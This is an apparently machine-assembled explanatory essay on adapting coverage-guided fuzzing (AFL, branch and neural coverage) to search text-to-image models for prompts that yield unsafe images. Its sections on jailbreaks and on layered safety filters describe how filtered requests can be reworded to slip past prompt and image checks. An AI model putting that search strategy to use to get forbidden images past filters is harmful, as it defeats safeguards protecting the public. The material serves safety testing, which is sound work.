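# Coverage-guided fuzzing for finding unsafe prompts in text-to-image models

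## Text-to-image models, safety filters and the parts of a fuzzer

Coverage-guided fuzzing is a method of testing software with a program called a fuzzer, which makes small random changes to an input and runs the software on the result. If the changed input makes the software do something no earlier input did, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes. Engineers use fuzzers to find crashes and security holes. Text-to-image models are also programs, though unusual ones, that take a written description, called a prompt, and return a picture. Some prompts produce pictures that the developer wants nobody to receive, and the developer would like to find those prompts before the public does. Whether a fuzzer can help depends on whether an image model can supply what a fuzzer needs from the program it tests.

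### From prompt to picture

Many of the best-known image generators, including Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E, are diffusion models. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, describe the method as "iterative denoising of random noise".

A text-to-image model first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several hundred numbers long. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a computer can calculate how close two texts are in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Some encoders also handle images. CLIP, a widely used one, puts images and sentences into the same space, so a photograph of a dog lies close to a sentence describing it.

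Next the computer fills a grid with random numbers drawn from a bell curve, which to the eye is static. A second network takes in the grid and the prompt's embedding, estimates what in the grid is noise, and removes a little of it. The slightly cleaner grid goes back into the same network, and after (typically) a few dozen rounds it has become a picture. Write p for the prompt, e(p) for its embedding, x₀ for the static and D for the denoising network, and each round is

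xₖ₊₁ = D(xₖ, k, e(p)),

with the finished image coming out at the last step. (Some versions add a little fresh noise along the way.) The network acquires this skill from captioned pictures that engineers have deliberately spoiled with noise, and for that reason the choice of training pictures matters for safety.

One prompt can give many different images because the formula also takes the noise x₀, which the computer draws anew each time. A tester who controls the software can fix the noise and get the same picture again, but users of an online service often cannot. For most purposes, then, a prompt stands for a distribution of images, and the answer to "is this prompt unsafe?" is a probability. Leng and colleagues estimated it by giving 1,184 prompts to seven models, making ten images per prompt with each, and scoring every prompt by the share of its ten images that a classifier flagged.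 On a set of prompts in Chinese, even the worst prompt for one model, Janus, gave an unsafe image only six times out of ten. If a prompt gives an unsafe image one time in ten, a tester who makes a single image will miss the problem nine times in ten, and a tester who makes ten images will still miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Denoising is no longer the only design for text-to-image models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model itself, whereas DALL·E 3 was a separate system. Leng and colleagues found that five such combined models produced more unsafe images than two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but part of the gap comes from the older design failing to follow complicated prompts. On 50 such prompts, 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled, and 75.5% were still garbled when the researchers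 replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. The classifier labelled nearly all the garbled images as safe. A low count of unsafe images can therefore mean that a model is well guarded, or only that it failed to follow the prompts.

### Where the safeguards sit

*SafeGuider* (2025) divides defences into internal ones, which change the model, and external ones, which put a filter around it.

The earliest safeguard is to filter unsafe pictures out of the training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures. They then generated 10,000 images from each version, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit harm. When 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, a classifier flagged 26.4% of the output. It still flagged 16.6% when none were unsafe, and 13.6% when the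 researchers removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged. They conclude that the model can combine things it learned from harmless pictures into an unsafe scene. This seems right to me, and it means that filtering the data leaves much of the problem to later safeguards. Replacing the text encoder with one retrained to suppress unsafe meanings reduced the 16.6% to 9.6%.

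External filters can check the prompt before the model generates an image. The crudest kind looks for forbidden words. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for testing image models, includes a filter of this kind with 14 word lists, and also a classifier that works on the prompt's CLIP embedding. A third approach keeps a list P of known unsafe prompts and blocks any prompt too close to one of them. The rule in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) discards a prompt p if some p* in P has S(e(p), e(p*)) < τ, and otherwise allows it. The paper calls S a similarity, but the rule only makes sense if S is a distance, with small values for prompts that are nearly the same. A prompt far from everything on the list passes this filter even if the resulting image is unsafe.

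A filter can also be applied at the last stage, to the finished image. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* that the filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4 compares the image's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of seventeen unsafe concepts. If any similarity exceeds a limit, the filter withholds the image. Filters of this type commonly return a black rectangle instead, so a tester learns that something triggered the filter but not what the image contained.

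Commercial systems combine these layers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists filtering of the training data, a language model that checks requests before they reach the image generator, and another model that inspects both the inputs and the final image. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts it had designed to be difficult. For the two versions of the model, 1.09% and 1.41% of those prompts produced an unsafe image that the filters would have let through. How much the system relies on the filters depends heavily on the subject. With sexual prompts, the first version produced a safe image only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. With political prompts, it produced a safe image 90.4% of the time, so the filters had little to block.

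OpenAI points out that these rates don't directly measure how often failures happen in ordinary traffic, because the prompts were deliberately difficult. But people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so a failure that happened once in a million images would happen 4,000 times a week.

Lists of unsafe content differ, but most include sexual content, violence and hate. Friedrich and colleagues use nine categories, including self-harm, animal cruelty and disasters, but have none for politics, while OpenAI and Leng and colleagues both do. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also counts company logos and cartoon characters as unsafe, and these make up 638 of the roughly 1,080 terms in its word lists. A search for unsafe prompts can only find what its list includes, so two testers with different lists may report different faults in the same model.

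### Prompts that attack and prompts that misfire

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past the filters and produce a forbidden picture. Dong and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the filter classes the new attempt as harmless and the picture keeps the meaning of the original request, which the filter would have blocked.

Other prompts produce unsafe images that the user didn't intend, as when somebody asks for toys and gets a picture of real guns. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) adopts OpenAI's term for such results, "spurious content". *ART* (2024) presents an automatic method for finding these cases and argues that they matter more than attacks, because most users mean no harm and the prompts contain no wording for a filter to catch.

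Friedrich and colleagues found that 1,000 safe prompts led to flagged images about 1% of the time, regardless of how much unsafe content was in the training data, a rate they attributed to classifier noise. *ART* reports some 15,600 prompts that three text classifiers had passed as harmless but whose images at least one image classifier had flagged. These findings are compatible because the *ART* prompts came from searching a public gallery for 81 harm-related keywords, with about a thousand prompts for each. They show that many such prompts exist, not that a typical user will often encounter one. If these prompts are rare in everyday use but common among certain kinds of prompts, that is a reason to search for them rather than only sample.

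The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. *Adversarial Nibbler* was a public competition in which volunteers tried to write prompts that seemed innocent but produced harmful images. Their intent was adversarial, but the wording was often something an ordinary user might have typed. A prompt that a fuzzer assembles has no intent behind it, so a tester can judge it only by its words and the resulting image.

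The distinction still matters because the two kinds of prompt call for different fixes. A jailbreak exposes a gap in a filter, and better filtering may close it. An innocent prompt that produces an unsafe picture is better handled in the model or in the check on the finished image, because blocking the prompt would also block legitimate requests. A search for jailbreaks should probably also start from requests that the filter already blocks, while a search for innocent prompts should start from everyday captions.

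### The four parts of a fuzzer

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs outside the range it expects. The name comes from Barton Miller's 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, which fed random characters to Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Miller's group published the results in 1990, and companies such as Google and Microsoft have since made fuzzing a routine part of development.

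The first part of a fuzzer is a set of starting inputs. For a program that opens picture files, these might be a few dozen valid files. For a text-to-image model, they are seed prompts. (The full phrase avoids confusion, because image software uses "seed" on its own for the number that fixes the random noise.) The second part is mutation, which changes those inputs. The fuzzer flips some bits in a file, or deletes or moves a block. With a prompt, it might replace a word or have a language model rephrase the sentence.

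The fuzzer then runs the program on the mutated input, and an oracle decides whether the test has exposed a fault. In Miller's experiments, the oracle only checked whether the program crashed or hung. For unsafe images, the oracle has to be a judge, meaning a classifier or a vision-language model that looks at the picture, and a judge can be mistaken. The fuzzer also decides whether to keep the mutated input in the corpus from which later mutations start, and it can keep an input even if it exposed no fault.

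This rule for keeping inputs is the easiest part to overlook, but it strongly affects how well a fuzzer works. Dong and colleagues name only three components (a pool of inputs, a mutation engine and an oracle) and treat changes to the pool as part of the pool. Manès and colleagues make updating the pool a separate step, but note that some fuzzers, such as Radamsa, skip it and never change their starting set. Such a fuzzer can only test inputs one round of mutation away from those the tester supplied. If a fuzzer keeps some of the inputs it produces, changes build up, and after ten rounds it may be working on inputs that nobody would have thought to write. But if it keeps everything, the pool fills with near-copies and most of the effort is wasted.

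The information the rule can use depends on how much of the program the fuzzer can observe. A blackbox fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. It is simple and fast, but *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) notes that it has difficulty reaching code behind a narrow condition. If a program checks for one particular four-byte value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Whitebox fuzzing, a term Patrice Godefroid introduced in 2007, analyses the code to work out what an input must satisfy to take a given path, then solves for such an input. This requires a lot of computation per test. Greybox fuzzing collects a little information that is quick to gather while the program runs, usually a record of which parts of the code were active, and otherwise relies on running tests quickly. AFL is the best-known example. Manès and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries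 are not always clear, since blackbox fuzzers may record something about each run and whitebox fuzzers often use approximations.

An image service on the internet is a black box because a tester sees only the prompt that goes in and the picture or refusal that comes out. With a model whose weights are public, the tester can also record the activity of the model's artificial neurons, which at least resembles greybox testing. Both are slow to test. OpenAI gives six seconds as the shortest time for a low-quality image from its faster model, which comes to 14,400 images a day if a tester makes them one after another. A fuzzer that runs 300 tests a second on ordinary software runs about 26 million a day. With so few tests available, a bad rule for choosing which inputs to keep does more harm.

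The greybox rule for keeping inputs needs to change for image generators. Ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs, so a new branch is a reasonable sign that a test has reached something new. A diffusion model carries out essentially the same sequence of calculations, with different numbers, whether the prompt describes a teapot or a massacre. The pictures do vary, but they also vary when the same prompt is run with different noise, so a picture unlike all the earlier ones does not prove that the prompt is worth adding to the corpus.

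## Branch coverage and how a fuzzer decides what to keep

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the greybox fuzzer that Michał Zalewski released in 2013, keeps a mutated input if it makes the program move between two pieces of code in a way no earlier input did. Many later greybox fuzzers copy or adapt this rule, so any rule proposed for image models is in effect a replacement for it.

The original AFL has had no new features since November 2017, according to AFL++, a community project that continues its development. AFL++'s *Technical "whitepaper" for afl-fuzz* preserves the original design notes, in which Zalewski calls the tool "a collection of hacks that have been tested in practice". The hacks are simple enough to work through by hand.

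### Counting moves between blocks

A program consists of blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run from start to finish without interruption. Branches join the blocks, as when an if-statement ends one block and leads to one of two others. The move from one block to the next is an edge, which AFL identifies by the pair of blocks it connects.

While the compiler turns the source code into a runnable program, AFL inserts a few extra instructions at each branch point. In simplified form they are:

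```
current = this block's number (random, but the same in every run)
map[current XOR previous] += 1
previous = current >> 1
```

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Here it combines two block numbers into one, which is used as an address in a 64 kB (65,536-byte) map. Each byte counts how many times the run passed through one pair of blocks.

The last line shifts the block's number one binary place to the right before storing it. If two blocks had the short numbers A = 1100 and B = 1010, then without the shift A→B and B→A would both give 0110, and AFL couldn't distinguish the two directions. A jump from any block back to itself would give 0000. With the shift, A→B gives 0110 XOR 1010 = 1100, while B→A gives 0101 XOR 1100 = 1001. The loops A→A and B→B give 1010 and 1111, so each of the four moves has its own address.

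The map has fewer bytes than there are possible pairs, so two pairs sometimes share a byte. In a program with 1,000 branches this happens to about 0.75% of pairs, rising to 7% at 10,000 branches and 30% at 50,000. Assigning pairs at random to 65,536 slots and counting those that land on an occupied slot gives nearly the same figures. A collision can hide a new pair by making it look like an old one. Zalewski accepted this risk because most of the programs he had in mind have between 2,000 and 10,000 branch points, and a map this small fits in the processor's fast cache, where the fuzzer can check it in microseconds.

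Recording pairs gives more information than recording blocks alone. The runs A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E visit the same five blocks, but the second contains the pairs BD, DC and CE, which the first lacks. Zalewski says this matters because security holes more often come from an unexpected move between blocks than from merely reaching a new one.

### The rule for keeping an input

AFL also checks roughly how often each pair occurred, by sorting the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, 32 to 127, and 128 or more. If a loop runs 48 times instead of 47, the count stays in the same bucket and AFL ignores the change, but if code that normally runs once runs twice, the count moves to a new bucket. The number of buckets is partly an accident of engineering, since eight fit into the eight bits of a byte. *Angora* (2018) explains that AFL keeps one table of counts for the current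 run and another for all runs, which has a bit for each bucket seen so far.

The rule is easy to write down. Let nᵢ(e) be the number of times input i makes the program take pair e, and let b(n) be the bucket that contains n. The features of the input are then

F(i) = { (e, b(nᵢ(e))) : nᵢ(e) > 0 }.

Let G be the set of all features of the inputs in the corpus. AFL keeps i if F(i) contains at least one feature outside G, and then adds F(i) to G. The whole procedure goes round in a loop:

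1. Take an input from the corpus and cut out any parts that can go without changing the map.
2. Mutate it, at first systematically (flipping each bit in turn, adding small numbers, inserting values such as 0 that often cause trouble) and later with random changes piled on top of each other.
3. Run the program on each mutated version, and stop any run that takes more than about five times as long as usual.
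4. Save inputs that crash the program in a separate place.
5. Add an input to the corpus if it produces a new pair or a new bucket, and otherwise throw it away.

The fuzzer keeps old inputs when it adds new ones to its corpus. Earlier programs evolved a single input, always moving to the version with the highest coverage, which did hardly better than blind mutation in Zalewski's tests. A file format may have features that can't appear in the same file, and a corpus lets the fuzzer explore several of them side by side. For most programs, the corpus grows to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10–30% of these are kept for new pairs, and the rest are kept for changed counts.

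### A new order can go unnoticed

G is a set of pairs and buckets, with no record of the order in which they occurred. AFL's whitepaper gives three runs to show what this means:

- Run 1: A→B→C→D→E
- Run 2: A→B→C→A→E
- Run 3: A→B→C→A→B→C→A→B→C→D→E

Run 2 is new because it contains the pairs CA and AE. Run 3 takes a very different route from the other two, but every pair in it has already occurred, so a fuzzer that tracked only pairs would discard it. A fuzzer that also used the buckets would keep it, because AB occurs three times in run 3 and only once in each of the others.

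The buckets don't distinguish between paths that take the same branches equally often but in a different order. A→B→A→C→A and A→C→A→B→A both contain AB, BA, AC and CA exactly once, so they have identical features, and AFL discards whichever it runs second. If A is a loop that waits for commands, B reads from a file and C closes it, then the first path is ordinary use, while the second reads from a closed file, which may be a serious error. If the error crashes the program at once, AFL will still detect the crash. But if the crash needs one more step and AFL ran the ordinary input first, it will discard the input that was one step from crashing.

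Keeping every new order would be worse in practice, because the corpus would soon fill up. A run of 20 commands, each either a read or a close, can take more than a million different orders. AFL ignores some real differences to keep the corpus small enough to use.

### Four bytes, one at a time

To see how the rule helps, suppose a program reads four bytes and crashes only if all four have particular values. Random guessing takes 256⁴ tries on average, the 4.3 billion mentioned earlier.

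Now suppose the program checks the bytes in order, each in its own branch, and stops at the first mismatch. An input with the right first byte reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, so the fuzzer keeps it and can look for the second byte from there. To count the tries, assume the following:

- The corpus starts with one input, in which all four bytes are wrong.
- On each try the fuzzer picks a parent from the corpus, with equal chances for all, and replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value out of 256.
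- It keeps the first input to match one byte, the first to match two, and so on.

When the best input so far matches k bytes, the corpus holds k + 1 inputs, and only the best of them can lead to the next match. The fuzzer picks that input with probability 1/(k + 1), the right position with probability 1/4 and the right value with probability 1/256. The step therefore takes 1,024 × (k + 1) tries on average, and the whole search takes

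1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240.

At 300 tests a second, that takes 34 seconds instead of 166 days. The advantage grows quickly with length. For n bytes, the same argument gives 128n²(n + 1) tries. For eight bytes, that is about 74,000, while blind guessing needs 256⁸, or roughly 18 billion billion.

This gain depends on the fuzzer keeping partial matches and on the program checking the bytes separately. If the program compares all four bytes at once, there is only one branch, and an input with three correct bytes takes the same side of it as an input with none, so the fuzzer can't detect progress.

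An image service that returns only a refusal resembles the single comparison, because a prompt that nearly got through looks the same as one that had no chance. The tester needs some equivalent of the separate branches to tell these prompts apart. The number of tests would not be the obstacle, since 10,240 tests take about 17 hours at six seconds an image.

### A comparison on GNU patch

Zalewski tested the rule on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits, called a diff, to a file. He started from a dummy text file that was not a diff and compared several versions of the fuzzer.

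| What guided the fuzzer | Blocks reached | Edges reached | Best input it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting file) | 156 | 163 | – |
| Nothing, short run | 182 | 205 | First 2 bytes of a diff |
| Nothing, long run | 228 | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| New edges | 1,452 | 2,070 | A diff with one chunk of edits |
| New edges and buckets (full AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | A diff with four chunks of edits |

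The long blind run had about as many rounds as the guided runs, so stopping early doesn't fully explain its poor result. Block guidance raised the number of edges reached from 265 to 1,130, edge guidance raised it to 2,070, and adding the buckets raised it to 2,597, nearly ten times the blind figure. Edge guidance also reached far more blocks than block guidance (1,452 against 855). A fuzzer that keeps inputs only when they reach new blocks apparently discards others that would have led to new blocks later.

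This experiment tested only one program, and its main measure is close to what AFL is built to increase. How far more coverage leads to finding more bugs is a separate question. Zalewski got a smaller gain in a second experiment, where he started from a valid diff and removed the random mutations, leaving only simple systematic changes that couldn't alter the file's length. The blind version reached 1,409 edges and full AFL reached 2,040, which is 45% more. Full AFL also found one crash, and the others found none.

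Two things changed between the experiments, so we can't attribute the smaller gain to the better starting file alone. But we would expect a smaller gain if much of AFL's advantage on the dummy file came from discovering the file format. A prompt fuzzer would need to do much less of this, because a text-to-image model accepts any string as a prompt and people can supply thousands of sensible captions.

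### Thinning the corpus

The fuzzer divides its time among all the inputs in its corpus, so keeping useless ones slows the search. If the corpus in the four-byte example also held 1,000 inputs whose mutations never reached a new branch, the expected number of tries would rise from 10,240 to 1,024 × (1,001 + 1,002 + 1,003 + 1,004), or about 4.1 million. That is about 400 times as many, though still fewer than blind guessing would need.

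Some inputs become redundant because a later input takes all the same pairs and more. AFL therefore picks a smaller set of favoured inputs that together still cover every pair. It gives each input a score that rises with its running time and file size, and for each pair it records the lowest-scoring input that takes it. It then goes through the pairs in order. If the favoured set doesn't yet cover a pair, AFL adds the input recorded for that pair and marks all of that input's pairs as covered.

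The set of inputs AFL favours may not be the smallest possible. Suppose one quick input takes AB and BC, another takes CD and DE, and a slow one takes all four. AFL will favour the two quick inputs, although the slow one would be enough by itself. Finding the smallest set is a set cover problem, and nobody knows a fast way to solve large cases. AFL's method is quick and usually produces a set five to ten times smaller than the corpus.

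AFL keeps the other inputs but skips them most of the time. While there are favoured inputs it hasn't yet mutated, it skips 99% of the rest. When there are none, it skips 95% of the non-favoured inputs it has mutated before and 75% of those it hasn't.

AFL++ inherited this procedure but seldom uses it to choose inputs. In *RandSet*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AFL++ for an hour at a time on FuzzBench, Google's collection of programs for comparing fuzzers. AFL++ chose its next input through the thinning procedure in only 1.61% of rounds, and otherwise made a weighted random choice from the whole corpus. The share was 10.16% on a separate group of programs. This is partly because the procedure stops early if the fuzzer has found no smaller or faster input since last time, which is usually the case once discoveries slow down.

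Their alternative is to shuffle the corpus and go through it once, keeping each input that covers something the earlier ones did not. This gives a different small set every time, so the fuzzer doesn't keep returning to the same few inputs. The set also has to cover only the frontier blocks, meaning those that lead to at least one unvisited neighbouring block. The sets averaged 4–6% of the corpus, and coverage rose by 16.58% on the separate group of programs but only 3.57% on FuzzBench. A smaller corpus seems to help, but how much varies a lot from one set of programs to another.

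### When two crashes count as one

A single bug can crash a program on thousands of different inputs, so AFL also uses the map to filter out duplicate crashes. It counts a crash as unique if the run contains a pair that no earlier crash contained, or lacks a pair that all earlier crashes had in common.

AFL can count the same bug more than once, because a program can reach the same faulty line by different routes. If the program takes one branch for inputs that begin with "a" and another for everything else, and both lead to the faulty line, AFL will count two crashes.

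*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked AFL's rule for unique crashes against actual bug fixes. The researchers fuzzed an old version of cxxfilt, a small utility that makes the names in compiled C++ programs readable, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that the rule classed as unique. They then ran every input on 812 successive versions of the program to see which fix stopped which crash. Nine bug fixes accounted for 57,044 of the inputs, an average of more than 6,300 per bug. This total somewhat exaggerates the rule's overcounting, because it pools many 24-hour runs and the rule compared crashes only within a run. But no single run found more than eight of the nine bugs, and the number of "unique" crashes in a run was at best weakly related to the number of bugs.

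The error could also distort comparisons between fuzzers. AFLFast, a variant of AFL that focuses more on rarely executed paths, produced many more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was small and not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066). A count of unsafe images has the same weakness, since a thousand images may come from one gap in a filter.

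A common alternative is to compare the chain of function calls active when the program crashed. On the same inputs, this gave 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is far better. But about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different causes, so a tester who kept one input from each group could miss a real bug.

AFL++'s developers eventually renamed "unique crashes" to "saved crashes", a weaker claim, according to the project's *Changelog*. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), which used AFL++ on a set of utilities, still found that a major difficulty was working out which of the reported crashes and hangs were reproducible.

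### What AFL++ has changed

*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) shows that AFL++ still uses the same eight buckets. It adds a coarser set for code on graphics processors, where thousands of threads may run the same instructions. The higher buckets in that set start at 512, 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. The right definition of "roughly the same count" evidently depends on the kind of program.

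The original AFL stored each count in one byte, which can't hold a number above 255, so a pair that occurred 256 times reset its counter to zero and looked as if it had never occurred. In *AFL++* (2020), Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues described a counter that skips zero when it wraps round, which improved both coverage and speed. In their experiments, stopping the counter at 255 instead made AFL perform worse.

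AFL++ can also get past the four-byte comparison in two ways. It can split the comparison into four one-byte checks when it compiles the program, which restores the separate branches the fuzzer needs. Or it can record the values on both sides of each comparison while the program runs, find one of them in the input, and replace it with the other. On libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, only the versions of AFL++ that recorded these values got far into the code.

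AFL++ can also capture more of the order in which blocks run by recording sequences of up to 16 blocks instead of pairs. With sequences of three, A→B→A→C→A contains BAC and A→C→A→B→A contains CAB, so the fuzzer can distinguish them. Sequences of four worked well on some programs, including the compression library zlib, but Fioraldi and colleagues found no setting that was best for every program.

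They still listed collisions in the map as a problem to solve. Since then the developers have raised the limit from 6 million edges to 4 billion, and Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists "collision-free coverage" among the features of AFL++. Even so, about 5% of edges carried no counting code until recently, according to the notes for version 4.33c in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of aflplusplus*. The developers have also switched off splicing, which joins parts of two inputs, by default because research showed that it did more harm than good. The fuzzer now uses it only after going through the corpus twice without finding anything.

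Splicing had been part of AFL for years, and it was probably not the only feature that people kept because of its reputation. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Dissecting American Fuzzy Lop* that people usually build on AFL without questioning its internal design, much of which nobody had tested.

*A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) used 645,000 hours of processor time to measure how AFL++ has developed over the years. Some techniques helped in isolated cases, but overall progress in reaching new code had largely stalled. The same pattern appeared in two other fuzzers, LibAFL and Fuzzilli.

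## What makes a measure work as coverage

Most refinements to AFL kept branch coverage but changed how it counts branches or chooses inputs. An image model has no useful branches to count, so a fuzzer for one needs a substitute. To judge the candidates, we need to define coverage exactly and identify which of its properties help a fuzzer find faults.

### A list of requirements, each met or unmet

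Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, in a standard textbook on software testing, define a coverage criterion as a rule or set of rules that imposes test requirements on a set of tests. For branch coverage, one requirement might be that some test goes from block A to block B. Let R be the full list of requirements, and let met(t) be the ones that test t meets. The coverage of a set of tests T is then

cov(T) = |⋃ met(t)| / |R|,

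where the union runs over all the tests in T. If there are four requirements, and one test meets the first two while another meets the second and third, the coverage is 3/4.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) derives three properties from this definition. Adding a test never lowers the score, because adding to a union can't remove members. The order of the tests doesn't affect the score. The score also has a maximum, so a tester can tell how much of the list remains.

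AFL satisfies the first two even though its corpus can depend on the order in which it runs the inputs. The same inputs in any order give the same set of features seen so far, G, because AFL discards an input only when all its features are already in G.

Developers usually can't reach 100% branch coverage because some branches can never run, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Kim and colleagues accept this and point out that developers can still aim for a reasonable level.

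### Diversity, novelty and surprise

Diversity is how much the tests in a set differ from each other. One way to measure it is to average the distance between all pairs. Unlike coverage, this average can fall when a test is added. If two tests give outputs at 0 and 10 on a line, the average is 10. Adding a third test with an output at 5 lowers the average to 6.7, even though the new test produced an output that neither of the others had.

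A diversity score also depends on the choice of distance. Two pictures can look alike to a person but produce very different activity inside a network. A diverse set of tests can still have low coverage, for instance if it contains only odd cases.

Novelty is how much a single test differs from earlier ones. It depends on order, because only the first of two identical tests is novel. Surprise is how much a test differs from the network's training data. A measure called surprise adequacy gives each input a surprise score with no upper limit.

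Surprise adequacy's inventors turned it into a coverage measure by setting a lower and an upper bound, dividing the range between them into buckets, and treating each bucket as a requirement. With bounds of 0 and 100 and twenty buckets, an input that scores 37 meets the requirement for 35 to 40, while an input that scores 250 meets none, even if it is interesting.

The same method works for almost any newness signal, including distances between images. But the coverage percentage depends on the bounds and the number of buckets, which someone has to choose. The same tests might give 90% coverage with ten buckets and 20% with a thousand.

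### The dispute over neural coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to do without buckets. Their measure, neural coverage or NLC, scores a set of tests by how widely the outputs of a network's neurons vary. For one neuron, the score is the variance of its output over all the tests. For a layer of m neurons, it is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov here means covariance, a measure of how far two neurons' outputs rise and fall together. The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

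Kim and colleagues use one neuron to show why variance doesn't fit the definition of coverage. Two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still contains the first two tests.

Yuan and colleagues noticed that variance can fall, so they update the score only when the variance rises. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example, if the tests at +5 and −5 came second, the score would stay at 100. If they came first, the score would go from 0 to 25, and the other two tests would raise it to 62.5.

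Kim and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by shuffling the same test images twenty times for each of three networks and two collections of photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest. On the larger ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. A gap that large could change which of two similar test sets looks better.

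NLC also has no maximum. A developer who sees a score of 6,000 can't tell whether the testing is nearly finished or has hardly begun, and Kim and colleagues conclude that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Yuan and colleagues argue that neuron outputs are continuous, and that a score based on buckets can reach 100% while most of the network's behaviour remains unexplored. They therefore say developers should push NLC as high as they can.

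They also have evidence that increasing NLC finds faults. They started a fuzzer from 1,000 pictures and had it distort them with changes such as blurring and rotation. When the fuzzer used NLC to choose which pictures to keep, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 resulting CIFAR-10 pictures, against 4,730 of 10,000 with random mutation. On ImageNet the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. However, the guided fuzzer could try up to 50 mutations before it kept one, while the random version always kept the first, so the comparison doesn't show how many faults each would find with the same number of runs, which is what matters when every run costs money.

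Kim and colleagues do not dispute this experiment, and they agree that NLC could help guide a search. They object to using NLC as a benchmark for how complete the testing is. They are right, because a fuzzer can use any newness signal that leads it to faults, but a tester who wants to report progress or decide when to stop needs coverage in the strict sense.

Kim and colleagues also object to how Yuan and colleagues checked NLC, which was to assume that some test sets must deserve higher scores than others. One assumption was that ordinary test pictures should score higher than pictures with small, carefully chosen distortions that left the network's answers unchanged. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and counted how many each set exposed. The ordinary pictures exposed 44 and the distorted ones 46. A difference of two faults is too small to show that the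 distorted set is better, but the result undermines the assumption that it must be worse. Anyone who proposes a measure for image generators will face the same difficulty, because there is no agreed ranking of prompt collections to check it against.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a measure of volume might also give real coverage, without fixed buckets. Suppose outputs lie on a line from 0 to 100, and each test covers everything within 5 units of its output. Tests at 20 and 24 together cover the stretch from 15 to 29, or 14% of the line. Adding another test never reduces this total, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it. Volumes are much harder to calculate in an image embedding, which has hundreds of dimensions. The tester would also still have to choose how far each test's coverage extends.

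### Why branch coverage helps a fuzzer

A measure can meet the definition and still be useless. "At least one test has run" is a perfectly good requirement, and the first test meets it. Branch coverage seems to help because of six further properties:

1. The requirements are fixed before testing starts.
2. The same input gives the same result every time.
3. New coverage is neither trivial to get nor quickly exhausted.
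4. A bug can't show itself unless its code runs.
5. An input that gets part of the way to a hidden place earns a reward.
6. Measuring coverage takes little time compared with running the test.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), which adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, gives a similar list. The coverage check should recognise new network states, run fast, work on many kinds of network, be hard to exhaust, and reward gradual progress. The list omits fixed requirements and a link between coverage and faults, both of which are difficult for image models.

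### Fixed requirements and repeatable results

The compiler fixes the list of branches before the first test runs. The list changes only when somebody changes the program, and two testers with the same program and tools get the same list. Images have no such list. A tester can divide the space of possible images into cells, or sort prompts into categories, but two testers will divide it differently and neither will be wrong. Once a tester settles on a division, the requirements count as fixed under the definition, but they describe the tester's view of the model rather than its structure.

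Ordinary software mostly gives the same result for the same input, with exceptions such as programs that check the clock. AFL++ runs an input several times and reports stability, the share of edges that appear in every run. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* that separate fuzzing campaigns on a program called Bloaty ended up with very different corpora, even though AFL++ rated it 100% stable. Timing can also make campaigns diverge. Fuzzers of the AFL family spend more effort on fast inputs, so a slight delay in the computer can make them pick a different input, and the effect grows from there.

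With an image generator, the variation is far larger. Suppose a prompt's pictures fall into four cells with equal probability. If a fuzzer runs that prompt ten times with new noise, it will reach 4 × (1 − 0.75¹⁰), or about 3.8, of the cells on average. If it also makes a trivial change to the prompt before each run after the first, such as adding a space, it will credit nearly three of those changes with new coverage that came only from the noise.

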